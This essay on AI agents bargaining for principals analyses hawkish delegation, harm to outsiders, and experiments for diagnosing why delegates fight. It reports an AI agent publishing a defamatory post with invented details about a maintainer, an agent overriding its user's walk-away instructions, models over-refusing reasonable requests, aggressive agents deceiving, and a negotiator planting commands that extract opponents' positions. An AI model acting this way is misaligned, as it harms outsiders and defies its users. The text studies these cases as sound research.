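Jackson and Morelli let each country's citizens choose their leader's bias ratio. They use the same two equal countries as before. A war costs each side 10 on average, and a leader with a ratio above 1.5 wants war unless somebody pays for peace. Citizens can choose a ratio of 1 or 3, and the other side sees their choice before bargaining starts. The table shows what each country gains or loses.

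| | Second country picks 1 | Second country picks 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First country picks 1 | Peace: 0 and 0 | Payment: -10 and +10 |
| First country picks 3 | Payment: +10 and -10 | War: -10 and -10 |

A leader with a ratio of 3 will keep the peace in exchange for 10, which is the most an unbiased leader will pay. The first country's citizens don't share their leader's taste for war, but they choose this leader because the other country will pay to avoid it.

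A country therefore raises its payoff from 0 to 10 by choosing a hawk when its rival has an unbiased leader. If the rival also has a hawk, the country gains nothing from choosing one, because it loses 10 in the war instead of paying 10. Jackson and Morelli conclude that one country will choose a hawk and the other won't. With these exact numbers, the second country is indifferent, so war between two hawks is also an equilibrium, though a fragile one. Their general result allows equilibria that end in war, but they find them less reasonable because a country would choose so extreme a leader only if it expected its rival to do the same.

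The tie disappears if the tougher ratio is 2. The hawk then gets 5, and the other country prefers losing 5 to losing 10 in a war. But each country would still rather be the one with the hawk. If they choose at the same time and neither can guess what the other will do, then in the symmetric equilibrium each picks a hawk half the time. They fight in a quarter of cases and lose 2.5 each on average. They would lose nothing if hawks were unavailable.

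A country can solve this problem for itself by moving first. Jackson and Morelli show that the first mover picks the highest ratio that still avoids war, and the other country gives in. A booking platform that gave every owner a stubborn agent and announced it would be in a similar position towards travellers who choose their agents later.

Citizens want a hawkish leader only because the other side can pay to avoid war. Without payments, a biased leader would just start wars that the citizens don't want. Jackson and Morelli point out that payments and enforceable treaties, which keep the peace between unbiased leaders, may indirectly cause wars by giving countries a reason to choose biased ones. In Krainin and Slinkman's model, where leaders stay in power for many periods, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war. When power is uneven, it may even select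 one who eventually takes it into a war.

### A hawk chosen under uncertainty

If everyone knew the stakes in advance, a country could pick a leader who was just tough enough. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the country has to choose a leader before it knows whether the winner of a war would take 40% of the loser's wealth, as before, or 60%.

With the larger spoils, each country's expected gain from war rises from 20 to 30 and its expected loss from 30 to 40. War still costs each country 10 on average, so an unbiased leader will pay at most 10 to avoid it. But the biased leader cares more about gains than about losses, so he demands more. A leader with a ratio of 2 now wants 10 instead of 5, and one with a ratio of 3 wants about 16.7, which the other side won't pay.

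| Leader's bias ratio | Winner takes 40% | Winner takes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Receives 10 - 5 = 5 | Receives 10 |
| 3 | Receives 10 | War, loses 10 |

When the spoils are smaller, the milder leader collects only 5 of a possible 10. The tougher leader collects all 10 but goes to war when the spoils are larger. If the chance of smaller spoils is 90%, the tougher leader brings in 8 on average and the milder one 5.5, so well-informed citizens pick the tougher leader and accept a 10% chance of war. At 80%, both leaders bring in the same average amount. At 70%, the tougher one brings in only 4 and the milder one 6.5, so the citizens should pick the milder one and stay at peace.

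### The other side has to know

A tough delegate improves the terms only if the other side knows about the delegate before making its demand. The refund case with the hidden court cost shows what happens when the other side doesn't know.

| Owner's agent counts | Traveller's agent believes it counts | Chance of court | Owner pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of her costs | All of her costs | 25% | $644 |
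| Half of her costs | Half of her costs | 0% | $600 |
| Half of her costs | All of her costs | 50% | $650 |

In the last row, the owner's agent often refuses when paying would have been cheaper for her, so hidden toughness leaves her about $6 worse off on average than in the first row.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) examined when a secret contract between a principal and an agent can still work as a commitment. It can't if the two have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract would fully solve the principal's problem of motivating the agent. Rivals can then assume that the principal has no reason to distort the agent's aims in secret. But Katz adds that these conditions usually don't hold. Terms that the principal includes to motivate the agent or share risk can then also commit the agent as a side effect.

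Something similar could happen with AI agents. A developer might reward its refund agent only for the money it recovers, because that is easy to measure. Owners may then learn to expect a stubborn opponent, even if they never see a traveller's instructions.

The principal must also be unable to back down quietly. Take the case with the $500 deposit, where the traveller should accept any refund above $300 and the owner would pay up to $500. An agent with a bias ratio of 2.9 holds out for about $497, and the owner will pay it if she can deal only with the agent. If she knows that the traveller can step in, she can offer $310 and wait for the traveller, who prefers $310 to court, to overrule the agent.

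A commitment can work even if the negotiator can back down. According to Chlass and Miettinen, theory suggests that when backing down carries a penalty that both sides know, commitment typically changes who gets what without causing waste. The risk of waste is greater when nobody can back down, or when one side misjudges how firm the other is.

### Can anyone verify an AI agent's instructions?

The other side normally sees only the agent's messages, so a written prompt works less well as a set of fixed orders than it might seem. In Li and Shi's tests, for instance, the counterparty never saw what the user had told the agent. The owner could send the traveller a copy of her prompt, but she would also have to prove that her agent was using it and that she wouldn't edit it later.

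Agents sometimes leak their instructions. Agents using the nine models that did best in Li and Shi's tests revealed something their user wanted to keep private in 12% of runs on the main tasks and 18% on a set of new ones. Opponents can also extract instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agent that won the most for itself planted commands in its messages that made opposing agents disclose their bargaining positions.

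Leaks like these mostly hurt a user who is bluffing, because they expose the lower offer the user would accept. They are a poor way to prove real toughness, since once people expect attacks that leak the prompt, a user can write a false minimum into it for the other side to find.

The choice of model is harder to fake than a prompt, since users can't retrain a commercial model. Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies and found that Google's model got 67% of the joint profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's got 27% as a seller. A buyer who knows which model the seller uses therefore has some idea how the talks will go. But the seller can change the model's instructions or switch models.

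A large company could instead build a reputation for fighting. If it handles thousands of refund claims with one agent and regularly goes to court over small sums, people will notice. A traveller with a single claim can't do this, so businesses will probably profit from a hawk more easily than their customers will.

Technology may eventually make verification easier. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better than people at showing each other their inner workings and at making conditional commitments, and that this would make more efficient outcomes possible. The same abilities could also help the owner prove that her agent is a hawk. That would prevent fights caused by misjudging the agent, but it would leave the traveller worse off.

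### People who bargain through others

Experiments with people give some support to the worry that delegation wastes money. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, noted that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, yet bargaining often breaks down in the real world. They suspected that this is because real principals usually send agents. When they compared face-to-face bargaining with bargaining through agents, they found substantially more inefficiency with agents.

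That result alone doesn't show that principals were choosing hawks, because agents may have their own reasons to prolong a dispute. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* describes the dominant view that lawyers escalate conflicts in ways that enrich the profession and leave clients no better off.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because an ultimatum is final whoever makes it. One possible explanation is that responders are reluctant to reject a delegate's low offer because the delegate would lose their fee. If so, the advantage may not carry over to software, which has no fee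 to lose.

Responders who used a delegate that the proposer did not see ended up with less, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer and made tougher offers. A hidden delegate can be a disadvantage even when the principal isn't trying to look fierce.

People don't always use a delegate to be tougher. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. It suggests that programming an agent in advance stops people from changing course in the heat of the moment. If so, an angry traveller might do better to write the agent's instructions before the owner's first reply arrives.

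### Do tougher instructions pay?

In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their instructions. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations and could walk away from a deal. A stronger model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

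Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, and they didn't reach significantly fewer deals, but they created less value for the two sides together. Warm agents reached significantly more deals than cold ones but got worse terms in them. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms, and warm agents earned more overall. So an assertive agent seems to risk less than an unfriendly one. These are correlations, though, and people who write friendly instructions may also write better ones in other respects.

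Negotiations often broke down in this competition. The agent with the best all-round results was prompted to prepare thoroughly. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates, and also secured a good share for itself, so a user doesn't have to choose between getting deals and getting good terms.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found a clearer disadvantage to fighting. In its simulated legal disputes, parties with a competing style settled less often and had a higher risk of litigation than parties with a compromising or collaborating style. The pattern held with two language models, and giving the parties more rounds to talk made little difference. The litigation risk is only an estimate because no real party went to court, but this study is the closest to the refund case.

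In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small market with real goods, asking for aggressive bargaining had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid and earned, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Volunteers told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should negotiate, and the company turned the answers into each agent's instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, with $100 each to spend. Stronger models did get better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice. Colleagues trading household items have little reason to fight, so aggressive instructions might still have an effect in a bitter dispute.

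Aggressive instructions can also have effects the user may not want. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), AI agents made deals with each other in a game of conquest, and those instructed to negotiate aggressively also deceived the others significantly more often.

Making an agent tougher may still be sensible, because many models bargain softly by default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make generous offers that the other side was likely to accept. A user whose agent concedes too easily can gain from firmer instructions even if nobody else sees them, because the agent will then act more as the user wants. This corrects the agent's aims and is not strategic delegation.

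Liang and Xu ran the closest test of strategic delegation with AI agents, giving an agent a different level of patience from its principal's. An agent that thinks delay does little harm can hold out longer, so a principal in a hurry might want to tell its agent that there is no rush.

When each round really cut the remaining profit by 30%, seven of the nine models did better as sellers when told the loss was only 10%. As buyers, three models gained from instructions that overstated patience, two gained from instructions that understated it, and four did best with accurate instructions. When the real loss was 10%, all nine models did best on average as sellers with accurate instructions, but Liang and Xu didn't test instructions that put the loss below 10%.

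The theory predicts this for some sellers, and the conditions favoured it. Both agents knew the patience levels in the instructions, so the opponent treated the exaggerated patience as real. Liang and Xu didn't test hidden instructions. They also changed only one side's instructions at a time, so the experiment can't show what happens when both principals exaggerate, which is when Jackson and Morelli's model leads to war.

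### Fights that the principal accepted

When a deliberately chosen hawk ends up in a fight, its principal will nearly always regret the fight, because the threat has failed and a settlement would be better. Asking the principal afterwards whether the fight was worth it therefore reveals less than asking whether they knew the risk when they chose the delegate and would make the same choice again.

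In the example with uncertain spoils, citizens who faced a 10% chance of war and picked the tougher leader made a good bet, even if they were unlucky. If the chance was 30% and they picked the same leader because nobody had told them so, they got a war they hadn't agreed to risk. The leader behaves the same way in both cases. Similarly, a traveller who selects "aggressive" from a menu may have accepted a somewhat higher chance of getting nothing, but not the loss of the deposit if the menu didn't mention it.

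An agent can also be tougher than its principal asked. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the agent that treated a flexible target as non-negotiable did so even though its user had told it not to "invent a stricter walk-away line". If the talks had failed as a result, the user would not have chosen that risk. In the same experiment, much of the benefit of having a user present came from the information the user supplied. Agents whose users only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing extra, while a proper conversation at the start was enough for a 7% gain.

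Even a well-informed principal chooses for only one side of the dispute. With a 90% chance of the smaller spoils, the country with the tougher leader gains 8 on average. Its rival, which had no say in the choice, loses 10 whether it pays or fights.

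## Conflicts whose costs fall on outsiders

Many fights also hurt people on neither side, such as the tenants of a building whose two owners stop paying for the heating while they sue each other. Economists call this harm to third parties an externality. It can arise without any agency slack, because if the owners don't care about the tenants, a delegate that does exactly what its owner wants will ignore them too.

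Suppose a hotel chain says that a booking site owes it $100,000, and its chance of winning in court is 50%. Each company sends an AI agent that counts all of the company's own costs. If the talks fail, the case goes to court and the chain's rooms disappear from the site for a weekend. This costs each company $1,000. It also makes 2,000 travellers pay $10 more for a room elsewhere, which comes to $20,000. (The numbers are invented.)

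Going to court is worth $49,000 to the chain and costs the site $51,000 on average, so both companies would prefer to settle for any amount in between. Settling saves the two companies $2,000 in total and saves outsiders another $20,000, but neither agent has a reason to consider the outsiders' savings.

If both agents know the odds, they will probably settle anyway, which happens to spare the travellers. But a small disagreement about the odds is enough to prevent a deal. Say the chain's agent puts the chain's chance of winning at 51.5% and the site's agent puts it at 48.5%. The chain's agent then wants at least $50,500, and the site's agent will pay at most $49,500. They go to court, and a disagreement of 3 percentage points causes a loss of $22,000. If one of the companies had cared about the travellers' money as much as its own, only a disagreement of more than 22 points could have prevented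 a deal.

Other small obstacles have the same effect. If lawyers charge $2,500 to draw up a settlement, the companies are better off fighting, even though the fee is far less than the fight costs everyone.

Higher costs make a settlement easier to reach only if those deciding take them into account. Even if the weekend cost the travellers $200,000, the companies would still save only $2,000 by settling, so their agents would bargain exactly as before.

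Outsiders don't always want peace, though. If the two companies fought by cutting prices, the travellers would gain from the fight and lose if a settlement ended it.

### Why outsiders don't pay for peace

The two agents' estimates are 3 points apart, which leaves them $1,000 short of a deal. The travellers could make up the difference for about 50 cents each, and each would save $10. They could in principle buy peace this way, just as citizens could pay off a leader who gains from war, but nobody will collect the money.

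One reason is that there are so many travellers. Learning about the dispute would take any of them more than $10 worth of time, and each would rather leave the payment to the other 1,999. They also don't know that they are among the people affected. Most may not have decided to travel that weekend yet, and afterwards they will notice only that rooms were expensive. The agents negotiate in private, perhaps for a few minutes, so the travellers have no chance to make an offer.

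A single tour operator that stood to lose the whole $20,000 would notice the danger, know whom to call and gladly pay $1,000. But a standing offer to pay for peace could backfire. In Jackson and Morelli's model, citizens choose a hawkish leader because the other side can pay to avoid war, and companies that knew the tour operator would pay would have a similar reason to threaten a fight.

When an AI agent does damage, its victims may not know whom to complain to. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim can see what the agent did but not who runs it. The company that hosts the language model knows which account made each request, but it can't easily tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. In one of their examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another firm's service with requests, and the firm can't see which account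 is behind them.

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asking the model's host to search its logs for that phrase. This wouldn't work for models that people run on their own hardware. Investigators can already trace some agents by combining records from several companies, but nobody will pay for that over a $10 loss.

The victim needs to know who runs the agent, but also needs a way to get the damage repaired. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public documents about AI agents to see which safeguards they made clear. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

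| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| How the agent's actions pass through its tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where someone can step in before an action | 6 |
| Independent checks on the result | 4 |
| Ways to undo or repair the damage | 2 |
| Ways to challenge what the agent did | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The agent's operator may have a complete technical log, while the passenger gets no notice and has no way to correct the mistake.

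The audit measured only what the documents described, and some companies may have safeguards that they don't publish. Research papers about tool use are also unlikely to explain an appeals procedure. But Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that describe in detail how agents run, so their sample should, if anything, make safeguards look more common than they are.

### Why loyalty doesn't help

A delegate that betrays its principal harms somebody who chose it, can change its instructions and will probably notice the harm. The travellers didn't choose either agent and can't instruct them. If the chain's agent had been ignoring the chain's court costs, making it more loyal would solve the problem. But more loyalty wouldn't help the travellers, because the agent ignores them on the chain's behalf.

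An agent can therefore do well on a test of loyalty and still be dangerous to everyone else. Li and Shi ran their 13 models through 36 scenarios, each under three sets of instructions and five times over. Two AI judges decided whether the agent had failed, and a separate program searched its messages for leaked secrets. Of the six kinds of failure in the test, only one concerns third parties, and it covers confidentiality. For instance, an agent that represents a witness fails if it names the other people who saw the incident. None of the six covers an agent that hurts an outsider to get its user a better deal. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so loyalty to the customer is a natural thing for the company to measure.)

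An agent can protect outsiders by refusing an order to hurt them, but the disobedience that Li and Shi found was seldom of this kind. The three worst models mostly refused reasonable requests. In the test's example, a user asks for a summary of their own notes, and the agent treats the notes as secret. These models failed 54% to 75% of the time on the original scenarios, and at least 76% of the time on 24 scenarios that Li and Shi wrote later.

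AI systems can also harm outsiders when there is no dispute. For example, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The case of an agent called MJ Rathbun, by contrast, began with a disagreement over a few lines of code.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

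Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and users download it about 130 million times a month. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, had found a small change that might make it faster. He wrote it up as practice for new programmers, which took longer than making the change himself would have.

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun submitted code for the task. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the submission. The project accepted new code only if a human could show that they understood it, and he had meant the task for human beginners.

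The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent presented made-up details as facts and searched the internet for personal information to use against him. The agent then linked to the post in a comment under the closed submission and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison 2026). It later apologised, but the post stayed online. According to heise online's *WTF*, the agent admitted going too far and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to discuss the work instead of the people.

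Strictly speaking, Shambaugh was a delegate for the other side rather than an outsider, because he made the decision on behalf of the project. But the attack targeted him personally, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply. The dispute also harmed people who had no part in it, including readers whom the post misled. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had invented, and had to retract it.

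The agent couldn't have gained anything from the project. The maintainers later decided that the faster code depended too much on the machine running it to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh's published account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes an apology that applied only "if" the experiment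 had harmed Shambaugh.

The operator also released the agent's instructions, a short file in plain English. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and allowed everything else. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

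The operator had given the agent one rule that protected other people, and the agent broke it. In that respect the attack was disloyal. But the operator was anonymous, lost almost nothing and left the agent running for another six days. An agent that cared only about its operator's losses would have had no reason to avoid the attack.

### Why the agent attacked

The agent may have imitated human resentment. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of angry posts by people who have had their work rejected. The attack used the language of discrimination and oppression, and the agent's instructions gave it a fitting role by telling it not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it. The operator had also connected it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up more of this style. Shambaugh thinks it makes no difference to the victim whether an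 agent is only playing a character.

An agent can imitate resentment without malice. If this agent had valued Shambaugh's suffering for its own sake, it would have had a reason to continue, but it apologised and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else. This is only weak evidence against malice, because the operator had told the agent to behave better. Imitated resentment is also hard to rule out, since a person with a grudge might have done everything the agent did, including the research and the apology.

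It is also possible that the agent misunderstood what had happened. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log it published on its blog after the attack, the agent complained that nobody had reviewed its code on technical grounds. It called it hypocrisy that Shambaugh had closed its 36% speed improvement when he had once got a 25% improvement of his own accepted. It didn't consider that he might have kept the task for beginners because they would learn from it. Its promise to read guidelines more carefully fits this explanation.

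But the agent had the most important fact. In its log, it quoted Shambaugh's statement that the task was "intended for human contributors". Even if he had treated it unfairly, that wouldn't explain why it attacked him before asking the other maintainers to look again. It mentioned appealing to them only as something to consider later.

The log better supports a third explanation, in which the agent was pursuing its task and the attack had no cost for it. The agent described the closed submission under "Obstacle encountered" and the post about Shambaugh under "Counterattack". One lesson it drew was that research on a person's past work can serve as a weapon. Near the end, it listed the difficulties it had faced: a command that wouldn't run without its full path, a wrong web address and some confusion about folders. It didn't mention any harm to Shambaugh there. In the bargaining model's terms,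 the agent's internalised cost appears to have been about zero.

The agent had nothing to lose by attacking, so even a very small reason would have been enough. It might have been trying to get its code accepted through public pressure, or it might just have been following its instructions to blog often and call things out. A human programmer in the same position would have had to think about their reputation and their next job.

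The attack was a poor way to get code accepted, which weakens this explanation. It was likely to annoy the people who approve contributions, who could have banned the agent's account. The agent didn't discuss that risk in its log, and it wrote about AI contributors' rights and a permanent public record as well as the code. It also wrote the log after the attack and in the same angry style, so the log may not describe how the agent actually made its choice.

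The explanations are compatible. Imitation probably best explains the tone of the post, and a misunderstanding may have led to the complaint. But people often leave angry drafts unpublished because they think about what would happen to them if they posted them. The agent faced no such consequences, which seems the best explanation for why its draft went online. Testing this would require giving the same agent something to lose and seeing whether it still attacked, which nobody can do now.

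### What nobody can check

The agent may not have acted on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, though he sets out his evidence in detail.

Part of that evidence is the agent's record on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code. The agent was active there day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the attack 8 hours into this period. It also did its research and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have by hand. But none of this rules out a short order from the operator. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do such a thing by itself, but pointed out that an operator could easily have told it to.

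Nobody outside has seen the private records that could settle the matter, such as the operator's messages to the agent and the text the agent produced before it acted. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the underlying model as unidentified, so researchers can't repeat the episode.

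It is also unclear what the agent's instructions said and who wrote them. The operator could have invented or shortened the file. Even if the file is genuine, OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own instructions, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not standing down appeared. The agent was following a careless order if a human wrote that line, but if the agent added it, the agent helped set the aims it later pursued, and a principal who checked only the original file would have missed the change.

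If the operator did order the attack, the agent was doing what its principal wanted. Shambaugh would have suffered just as much, and somebody would still have had to find the operator before liability could be settled.

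## How to tell this cause from miscoordination and malice

Nobody can say for certain why MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, partly because records are missing and partly because a single fight can fit several causes equally well. In the refund case, the transcript would show the same offer, refusal and court date whatever the agent's reason was.

Asking the agent for its reasons is unreliable. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how they had compromised. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports 11 cases in which a model accepted an offer that it had recommended rejecting in its own written explanation. A more informative test is to run the same dispute many times, change one condition and count the fights.

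### What each cause predicts

A delegate that fights because others bear the losses should fight less when it bears them itself. A test of this has to keep the total loss the same, since even a faithful delegate would fight less if fighting caused its principal greater losses.

A delegate that fights as a gamble to keep its position should stop fighting if its principal removes the minimum score for keeping that position and gives it credit for every point it gains. Penalizing it for fighting won't help if it cares only about keeping its position and that depends only on the principal's result.

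Delegates that miscoordinate would rather settle, so they need a clear way to reach agreement. Ideally, both see the same odds and costs, and an offer becomes binding once the other side accepts it. Even non-binding talk can help. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Each did best by attacking alone, but both preferred peace to attacking each other. Across four models, 65% of games without messages ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the agents could message each other. Nearly all the attacks in the games without messages came in the first round, before either agent had learned anything about the other, so mistrust probably caused many of them. Even with messages, an agent could still gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the remaining attacks were disproportionately one-sided.

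A malicious delegate can be expected to take an option that hurts the other side even if it gains nothing. In a test, the option should leave the delegate slightly worse off, because a delegate that is merely indifferent to the other side might otherwise choose it at random.

| Cause of the fights | Delegate bears the loss, total unchanged | Principal drops the pass mark | Clear channel for agreeing | Costly option to hurt the other side |
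|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others pay | Fewer fights | No change | No change | Not used |
| Gambling to keep a position | No change | Fewer fights | No change | Not used |
| Miscoordination | Perhaps fewer | No change | Fewer fights | Not used |
| Malice | Perhaps fewer | No change | No change | Used |

The "perhaps" entries mean that no single column is enough to identify the cause. A malicious delegate may decide that hurting the other side isn't worth it once it has to bear the costs of a fight. Making delegates bear the costs also widens their bargaining range, so fewer misunderstandings end in a fight. If fights become rarer under this change, the delegates had been ignoring some of the costs, but something else may have started the fights. Repeating the test with a clear communication channel would show how much of the effect depends on misunderstandings.

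Poor information can also look like selfishness. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), AI agents managed different stages of a supply chain. When the experimenters improved the agent at one stage, it cut its own costs but raised the chain's total costs. The pattern disappeared when the agents shared information, which suggests they hadn't been able to see the harm they were causing.

The option to hurt the other side needs the most care. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could give up some of their own money to destroy five times as much of somebody else's. But the targets had earned their money by looking up an AI model's answer, and the experiment's designers expected most of the destruction to come from a feeling that the money was undeserved. A prompt in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) offers models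 a similar choice right after their partner has refused to cooperate, so it measures punishment. To test for malice, the experimenter should offer the option before any dispute begins, and also when the delegate is already far ahead, because a delegate that only wants to beat the other side would have no reason to use it then.

A model may punish others for no good reason. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models could pay to punish other players after seeing what each had given to a common pot. Some punished the most generous players from the first round, when the punishers had nothing to avenge. Whether a model did this depended on its size and on the prompt's word for the penalty, which looks more like confusion than malice.

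### Dividing 100 points

Suppose two principals have 100 points to divide, and each sends an AI delegate. A fight destroys 20 points and splits the rest equally, so each principal gets 40. Each delegate also has a score of its own. If it settles, its score is the number of points its principal gets. If it fights, its score is 50 minus the part of its principal's 10-point loss that the experimenter charges to it, which is 0%, 50% or 100%. A fight is therefore worth 50, 45 or 40 to the delegate's score, while the principal gets 40 in every case. (The set-up is invented.)

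The instructions should tell the delegate to act for its principal and explain the score without telling the delegate to maximise it, because a delegate that maximises its score when told to is only obeying.

First, a simple program plays the other side and makes one final offer of 42, 44, 46 or 48 points. Any of these is better for the principal than a fight. The table shows how many of the four offers each kind of delegate would refuse.

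| What the delegate cares about | Charged 0% | Charged 50% | Charged 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its principal's points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Its own score, minus half a point for each point the other side gets | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The lowest offer a delegate accepts also shows how much weight it gives to its principal's losses. If a delegate that loses nothing itself by fighting accepts 47 but refuses 45, it values a fight at about 46, which means it gives its principal's 10-point loss about 40% of its full weight.

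Offers of 35 and 55 help to catch mistakes. All three delegates in the table would refuse 35 and accept 55, whatever the charge.

This fight has a certain result, so the delegate can't gamble on it. To test for gambling, the experimenter could let a fight give the principal either 80 points or none, with equal probability, which keeps the average at 40. A delegate that keeps its position only if it brings back at least 50 points would refuse all four offers under every charge, and should accept them once that requirement is removed.

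The experimenter also needs to check that the delegate understands the rules by asking what score it would get and how many points its principal would get from each choice. It is better to ask a separate copy of the model, because the questions draw attention to the principal's loss.

Finally, the model should play the same game for itself, with no principal. Suppose it is charged nothing for fighting, so a fight is worth 50 to its score. If it refuses an offer of 44 when playing for itself but accepts it as a delegate, it is giving some weight to its principal's loss. If it refuses both times, the principal seems to make no difference. Now suppose it is charged enough that a fight is worth only 40. If it still refuses 44 when playing for itself, it must have some reason to fight other than leaving the cost to others.

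Adding a principal can change more than the costs, though. Pan and colleagues found that having a user in the conversation roughly doubled the rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as false claims and invented urgency, even when the user sent only neutral, preset phrases. So in the version without a principal, someone with nothing at stake should send the delegate the same kind of messages.

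### When both sides can adapt

A program that makes fixed offers can reveal the least a delegate will accept, but it can't show how often two delegates would fight, because a second delegate may change its offers when it learns who bears the costs.

Suppose delegate B makes one final offer to delegate A, which cares only about its own score. B bears its own side's loss in full. If A does too, B can offer 41 and A will accept. If A bears none of its side's loss and B knows this, B will offer 51 and A will accept. They don't fight in either case, so A's much greater willingness to fight shows up only in the terms. If B doesn't know that A bears none of the loss, it will still offer 41 and they will fight every time. The experimenter therefore has to vary how much of the loss A bears separately from what B believes about it, and record the terms of each settlement as well as the number of fights.

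Changing the charge for both sides at once can also hide the effect. When both delegates discount costs equally and each expects the other to concede less, the fight rate can stay the same. Researchers who lowered both charges from 100% to 50% might see no extra fights and wrongly conclude that the delegates count every cost. The experiment should also include games in which only A's charge changes and games in which only B's does.

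Equal odds cause another problem because, if neither delegate is charged, the only split both would accept is 50-50, which is also the obvious way to divide 100 points. The experimenter could avoid this by letting a fight leave 50 points for A's principal and 30 for B's. A fight is then worth 60, 55 or 50 points to A's score, so an equal split is never better for A than fighting.

### The closest experiments so far

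Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that varies who bears the loss from a fight between AI delegates while keeping the total loss fixed. Payne's crisis simulation, for example, had games with and without deadlines but never counted deaths in the score.

The cleanest related test concerns helping rather than fighting. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could either keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to discover a danger facing its partner. Discovering the danger won the team a prize. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the prize while keeping the total fixed, and used a scripted partner so that nothing else depended on the share. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gained from helping only if it received more than 45% of the prize.

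OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 5 points below the break-even level and always helped when it was 5 points above. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their written reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

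These results suggest that a private cost stated in a prompt can strongly affect some models and hardly affect others. In the 100-point experiment, Sol might therefore refuse offers when it is charged nothing, while Fable might accept them, but this is a guess because failing to help a partner is different from starting a fight. How often Fable helped also depended on the set-up. When a second AI agent replaced the script, Fable looked for the danger in 56% of cases with no fee and in only 6% with a fee of 0.15.

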